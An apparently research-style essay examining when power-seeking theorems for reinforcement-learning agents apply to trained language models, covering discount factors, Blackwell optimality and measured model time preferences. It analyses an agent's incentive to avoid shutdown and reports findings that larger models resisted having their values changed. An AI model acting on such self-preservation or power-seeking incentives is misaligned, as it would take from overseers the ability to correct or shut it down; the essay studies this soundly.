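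For the shutdown result, however, it is enough that an agent's optimal policies are average-optimal, because Theorem 6.13 concerns where such policies end up. The agent doesn't have to be above the Blackwell threshold, though ties still need separate treatment. In deterministic environments, the threshold for average optimality is much lower. Allamigeon and colleagues cite a 1996 result by Uri Zwick and Mike Paterson that 1/(1−γ) is at most 8Wn³ at this threshold.

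Even that bound can be far higher than a particular environment requires. In the shutdown example with m = 100 and integer rewards from −10 to 10, there are 105 states, so the general bound on 1/(1−γ) is about 93 million. A direct calculation gives about 1,950. In the hardest case, the best final state has reward 10, the shut-down state has reward 9 and every corridor state has reward −10. Compared with being off, the agent loses 19 per step in the corridor and gains 1 per step afterwards. Staying on is better when γ¹⁰⁰ > 19/20, or γ > 0.9995.

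Random transitions remove this advantage. In the long-shot environment, an agent that keeps trying eventually succeeds with probability 1, so the average reward is 1 for trying and 0 for waiting. The threshold for average optimality is therefore the same as the Blackwell threshold. If an agent could reach its final states only through a similar chain of unlikely successes, the average-reward theorem would describe only agents with an extremely long horizon.

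These are worst cases, and the deterministic ones depend on finely balanced rewards. In *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games*, Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo (2026) let an adversary choose the environment and rewards, then add independent random noise to each reward. They prove that a variant of policy iteration, a standard algorithm, solves the resulting games in polynomial expected time, although all known deterministic algorithms need exponential time in the worst case. The theorem concerns computing time, so it doesn't by itself locate the threshold in a typical environment, but it suggests that noise in the rewards removes the hardest deterministic cases. Noise does little for the long shot, where the difficulty comes from the small probabilities. They also cite an earlier lower bound that rules out extending their result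 to random transitions.

### Learning such policies from samples

All of this assumes that the rewards and transition probabilities are known. Boone and Tuynman (2025), in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, studied a learner that must estimate them by acting. In their opening example, one policy earns 2 per step in the long run and another earns 2 + θ, but the first collects more reward early on. The first is Blackwell-optimal if θ is exactly zero, but the second is if θ is even slightly positive. No finite amount of noisy data can establish that θ is exactly zero, so the learner can never be sure that the first policy is Blackwell-optimal.

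Boone and Tuynman's algorithm, HOPE, can still guess well. It tries actions at random and builds an estimated model. After t steps, it treats differences of up to t^(−1/4) as ties and breaks them with the next criterion (the bias, then the later terms). In the example, it recommends the first policy until the data rule out a tie. Theorem 1 states that the probability of a wrong recommendation goes to zero for average optimality, Blackwell optimality and every criterion in between.

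Knowing when to stop is harder. By Theorem 2, a learner whose error probability vanishes can stop in finite time with a guarantee at any chosen confidence level only if the environment has exactly one Bellman-optimal policy. A policy is Bellman-optimal if, judged by its own values, no alternative action improves its average reward, or its bias where average reward ties. The condition is the same for all the criteria, so aiming only for average optimality doesn't make a guarantee easier to get.

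Both theorems assume that the agent can reach every state from every other state. This excludes irreversible shutdown, after which a learner cannot go back and sample anything else.

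## How to judge whether a real agent is close to the limit

An AI system trained by reinforcement learning can have two discount factors. One is a setting in the training algorithm that controls how strongly a late reward reinforces an early action. The other describes how the trained system weighs sooner outcomes against later ones, assuming it does so consistently. The theorems concern an agent that acts optimally by its own rewards and γ, so the second discount factor is the relevant one, but developers directly choose only the first.

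### Discount factors in training

Language models are usually trained with γ set to exactly 1. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that nearly all training frameworks use this value and that developers rarely try another. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) explains the choice by noting that a model typically gets a single reward at the end of its response, such as for a correct answer, and any γ below 1 would shrink that reward for longer responses. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that episodes are short sequences of tokens, the word fragments that a model writes one at a time. The main experiments in *TPPO* (2026), which train models to reason, also use γ = 1.

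With γ = 0.99 per token, a reward that arrives after 1,000 tokens is discounted to about 0.004% of its value. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) considers starting with a lower γ and raising it to 1 during training, but rejects the idea as impractical, mainly because it would suppress the end-of-response signal that training depends on.

Some developers do discount, usually to make a model finish sooner. In a *GEM* (2025) experiment, a small model learned to guess a hidden number between 1 and 50 from higher-or-lower hints. Training with a smaller γ led it to use fewer turns, approaching the roughly 5.6 that binary search needs. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes training with a separate γ for each type of reward. Lowering the γ for correctness made the model quickly give up on approaches that didn't seem to lead straight to an answer. The γ used in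 training can therefore change how patiently a model works within an episode, but that is weak evidence about how it weighs anything beyond the episode.

### Episodes that end

Training at γ = 1 differs from the average-reward case if the episode ends. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) treats a response as an MDP whose states are the texts written so far. An end token takes the model to a final state that it can't leave and that gives no reward.

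Whatever the model writes, it reaches that final state after a finite time and stays there, so there is only one recurrent state distribution (RSD). Every policy has an average reward of 0, so every policy is average-optimal, including one that writes nonsense. Theorem 6.13 doesn't help here because it compares sets of RSDs, and a single RSD leaves nothing to compare.

Although the policies all have g = 0, Blackwell optimality still distinguishes between them by their bias h, which in this case is the expected total reward. A Blackwell-optimal policy therefore maximizes expected total reward, which is also the training objective at γ = 1, and then breaks ties using later terms of the expansion.

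Even when episodes repeat, reward per episode and average reward per token can rank policies differently. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a new question follows each answer. One policy answers correctly 90% of the time in 100 tokens, and another answers correctly 80% of the time in 50 tokens. The first earns more per episode, but the second has the higher average reward because it earns 0.016 per token against the first's 0.009.

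Theorem 6.13 would apply again if each finished text were its own final state and gave its reward at every later step. Average reward would then equal the reward for the episode, and the theorem would imply that optimal policies tend to end in larger sets of texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a fixed length limit, all but about one in 50,000 possible texts run to the limit. If every text had an independent random reward, the best one would almost certainly be as long as possible. But we shouldn't expect this of a trained model, because real rewards for answers are far from independent and random.

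Ayoub and colleagues apply Blackwell optimality to the version with one final state. If a policy succeeds with probability p and its successful responses take L steps on average, then its discounted value is

p × (1 − (1−γ)(L−1)) + an error of order (1−γ)².

Near γ = 1 the probability of success dominates, and length matters only between policies that succeed equally often. By their Theorem 3.6, every Blackwell-optimal policy maximizes the probability of success and, among the policies that do so, has the shortest successful responses. (They prove that such a policy exists when the class of available policies is finite.)

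If γ is too low, speed takes priority over reliability. In one case of the three-policy example, a quick policy succeeds 90% of the time and has a value of 0.9γ, while a slower one always succeeds and has a value of 0.5γ² + 0.5γ³. The quick policy has the higher value at every positive γ below about 0.932.

Ayoub and colleagues multiplied the reward for a correct answer by γ once for every token of reasoning. They left the reward for correct formatting undiscounted and compared the results with ordinary training at γ = 1. The table shows some of their results on mathematics tests, with accuracy in percent and average response length in tokens.

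| Model and test | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, γ < 1 | Length, γ = 1 | Length, γ < 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.06 | 91.07 | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.87 | 81.07 | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.80 | 64.55 | 491 | 385 |
| Phi-4, AMC 2023 | 51.00 | 61.00 | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4, OLYMPIAD | 36.91 | 35.67 | 1,060 | 708 |

The responses became much shorter and accuracy mostly held up, as the theorem predicts for γ close enough to 1. But the researchers chose γ by trial, reporting the setting with the shortest responses among those that matched or beat the undiscounted model's accuracy in training. That procedure can find a γ that does little harm to accuracy, but it doesn't show that the trained policy is Blackwell-optimal or optimal in any other sense. When they lowered γ further for a smaller model, responses kept getting shorter and accuracy could fall.

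Patience has the opposite effect here from the shutdown example. All successful responses end in the same final state and earn reward only when they reach it, so an agent near the Blackwell limit goes there as soon as it can without making success less likely.

### What behaviour reveals about patience

Watching what a trained system does, instead of asking how developers trained it, runs into a different problem. Proposition E.30 in the paper by Turner and colleagues takes any reward function R, any γ strictly between 0 and 1, and any other value γ* in the same range. It constructs a second reward function R′ that has exactly the same optimal policies at γ* as R has at γ:

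R′(s) = V*(s, γ) − γ* × (the best expected V* of the next state).

The construction makes the new optimal values equal to the old ones, V*, so the agent ranks its possible next states just as before.

In the example with left, right and detour, an agent with γ = 0.9 goes right, but with the same rewards and γ = 0.5 it would go left. With the rewards in the last column below, an agent with γ = 0.5 also goes right.

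| State | Reward for the agent with γ = 0.9 | Reward for the agent with γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 2.92 |
| Left's final state | 0.6 | 3.00 |
| The extra state on the detour | 0 | 2.92 |
| Right's three unpaid states, in order | 0, 0, 0 | 3.24, 3.60, 4.00 |
| Right's final state | 1 | 5.00 |

An impatient agent that is rewarded for progress along the way can make the same choices as a patient agent that isn't, so an observer who sees only the choices can't tell them apart. Estimating the discount rate γ therefore requires an assumption about the rewards. Experiments on language models usually offer sums of money and treat those sums as the rewards.

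Those experiments gave conflicting results. In *LLM economicus?* (2024), every model tested discounted more steeply than people do, for sums up to $1,000 and delays from one month to 50 years. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues found the reverse in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026). They fitted answers to a standard questionnaire with the curve 1/(1 + kd), where d is the delay and k is the discount rate. The models' k was below 0.005, compared with about 0.013 for people. Asking a model to reason step by step made a small version less patient and a larger one more patient.

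*Utility Engineering* (2025) describes a test that offered models a choice between $1,000 now and $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, the amount at which a model was indifferent gave one point on its discount curve. GPT-4o's curve was close to the hyperbolic form 1/(1 + kd), where d is the delay, and far from the exponential form that a constant γ produces. The hyperbolic fit improved with model size. However, the main analysis excluded models whose answers gave no consistent curve, and *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) suggests that there may be many such models. For most of the models tested there, the fitted choices didn't have the regular pattern that ordinary discounting would produce.

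It is also unclear whose patience these questions measure. The prompts in *EconEvals* (2025) ask a model to choose on a user's behalf, and some of them specify the user's interest rate. In a conversation reproduced in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model that had picked a typically human switching point explained that it had no time preference of its own and had estimated what people would choose. (Such an explanation may not describe how the model really arrived at its answer.)

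Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models could use a time horizon at all. They offered $20,000 in six months or a larger sum in ten years, and in the key cases set a deadline of one to five years, which only the first option could meet. A small model, Qwen3-4B, chose the option that missed the deadline about half the time, mostly because of the order in which the options appeared. Several of the strongest models they tested passed this basic test, choosing correctly at least 95% of the time. The weaker models' answers to now-or-later questions may therefore be poor evidence of how they would plan. Rios-Sialer and colleagues could also shift Qwen3-4B's preference toward either the sooner or the later reward by altering its internal activations, which suggests that a measured preference needn't be a fixed property of the model.

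Games with real consequences over several rounds are closer to the theory's setting, but they make γ hard to isolate. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) fits a discount factor together with a model's preferences, its tendency to plan only one step ahead, and its errors. A low contribution to a shared pot might mean that the model cares little about its partner, plans poorly, or discounts the future, and in the fit, more of one explanation can make up for less of another. The games also lasted at most five rounds. With γ = 0.99, the fifth round gets only 4% less weight than with γ = 1, so such games can hardly show whether a model is near the limit.

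Abels and colleagues also found that preferences estimated from standard questionnaires didn't consistently predict how the models played. All three models weighted their own payoff and their partner's about equally on the questionnaires, but gave almost no weight to their partner's in the games. The questionnaires didn't cover time preference, but this mismatch is a reason to be cautious about inferring an agent's horizon from its answers to questions about money.

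### Hyperbolic discounting and a constant γ

If the hyperbolic pattern does reflect a system's own preferences, no single γ describes them. For example, an agent that discounts hyperbolically at the human rate, k = 0.013 per day, prefers $50 today to $100 in 100 days, because the later sum is worth about $43 to it now. If both payments are a year further away, it values them at $8.70 and $14.20 and prefers to wait for the $100. Once that year has passed, it will prefer the $50. The theorems assume a constant γ, which rules out such reversals because delaying both payments equally multiplies both values by the same number.

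Hyperbolic weights also fall so slowly that their sum is infinite. If an agent with a constant γ can lose 1 reward per day for a year to gain an extra 0.1 per day forever after, it accepts only if γ is above about 0.9997 per day. A hyperbolic agent that looks infinitely far ahead accepts at every k, as an average-reward agent would. But at k = 0.013, the gains take about 47 million years to outweigh the loss, so a hyperbolic agent that counted only rewards within a realistic lifetime would refuse. The measurements cover decades at most, so they can't show that the same curve continues beyond that.

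### Optimality, observation and finite states

Besides patience, the theorems assume that the agent acts optimally and fully observes its environment. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments, and that agents can't fully observe most real tasks. Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille's approximate version of Blackwell's theorem covers partial observation, but it shows only that nearly optimal strategies for patient agents exist. Turner and colleagues left it to future work to extend the power-seeking results to partial observation.

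The finiteness requirement is less of an obstacle if a task has a length limit, because there are then finitely many possible texts. But there are so many that general bounds on the discount factor based on the number of states become useless. An agent whose memory can grow forever has infinitely many states and might have no Blackwell-optimal policy.

The action that seeks power can be different for an optimal agent and a suboptimal one. In an example from Turner and colleagues, an agent goes left or right. On the left it can easily reach two final states. On the right it can reach three, but two of those require finding one particular action among 10^(10^10). With independent uniform rewards and γ = 1, an optimal agent has more POWER on the right (3/4 against 2/3). An agent that has only explored at random will almost certainly know just one final state on the right, so it does better on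 the left (2/3 against 1/2). Turner and colleagues define a version of POWER that depends on the policies the agent knows, and under that definition the optimal agent seeks power by going right and the other agent by going left.

Turner and Tadepalli drop the assumption of optimality in their work on retargetable decision-makers, which also forms part of Turner's thesis. The counting argument needs only a decision procedure whose choice switches when the rewards do. In their Pac-Man example, suppose the utilities 10, 5 and 0 are assigned to death and two fruits, which can be done in six ways. An agent that picks each outcome with probability proportional to e^(utility/5) dies with probability 67% if death has utility 10, 24% if it has utility 5 and 9% if it has utility 0. Death is therefore more likely than a fruit in only two of the six assignments, the same count as for an agent that always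 picks the best outcome. Even an agent that always picks the worst outcome would die in only two of the six.

This handles mistakes, but the agent must still be patient when some outcomes take longer to reach. In the shutdown example with 100 corridor states and γ = 0.99, suppose the reward per step is 9 in the shut-down state, −10 in each corridor state and 0 in each final state. The agent chooses *off*. Now swap the rewards of the shut-down state and one final state. Staying on now leads to 9 per step forever, but the corridor's negative rewards outweigh this, so the agent still chooses *off*. It switches to staying on only if γ is above about 0.9936. If all the outcomes were equally far away and the routes to them gave the same rewards, it would switch at any positive γ.

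Developers set a trained network's utilities only indirectly, through rewards and data. Calling the network retargetable therefore means claiming that rewarding a different outcome in training would reliably change which outcome the finished system pursues. How far that holds depends on the training method and can't be determined from the counting argument.

### From most reward functions to trained systems

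Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to generalize beyond optimal policies and finite MDPs, but they say they haven't proved that superintelligent agents will seek power. They argue that, without other information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking where the theorems' conditions hold. They also say that even designers who try to specify a good reward function may find it hard to avoid the bad ones.

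The argument's use of "most" is its weak point when applied to trained systems, because it counts every permutation in an orbit equally, and training doesn't pick among permutations evenly. *Utility Engineering* reports that the preferences of different language models became more alike as the models grew. Larger models were also less willing to have their values changed, and they strongly disfavoured outcomes that gave them coercive power, though a few capable models were exceptions to the finding about power. These findings come from answers to forced-choice questions, so they are as uncertain as the answers to the questions about money. Still, they are evidence about which preferences training produces, which a count over all permutations can't provide.

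Competition may well push developers toward patient agents. If an agent earns its reward only by completing a task, the discount factor γ must be at least 0.993 to keep half the reward's value over 100 steps, and at least 0.99993 over 10,000 steps. Developers who want to automate long projects therefore have a reason to train with γ at or very near 1. The agent might be patient only until the project ends, but if it gets nothing for unfinished work, it still has a reason to avoid being switched off before it finishes, and this argument doesn't depend on Theorem 6.13.

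Training with short horizons would weaken that incentive, but the results from Ayoub and colleagues suggest that although a little discounting can leave accuracy nearly unchanged, too much reduces it. The source of the rewards also matters. In Proposition E.30, they come from the optimal values of a more patient agent. A supervisor who scores every step by how promising it is in the long run would supply much the same kind of reward, and an agent with a low γ that maximized those rewards could act just as a patient one would.
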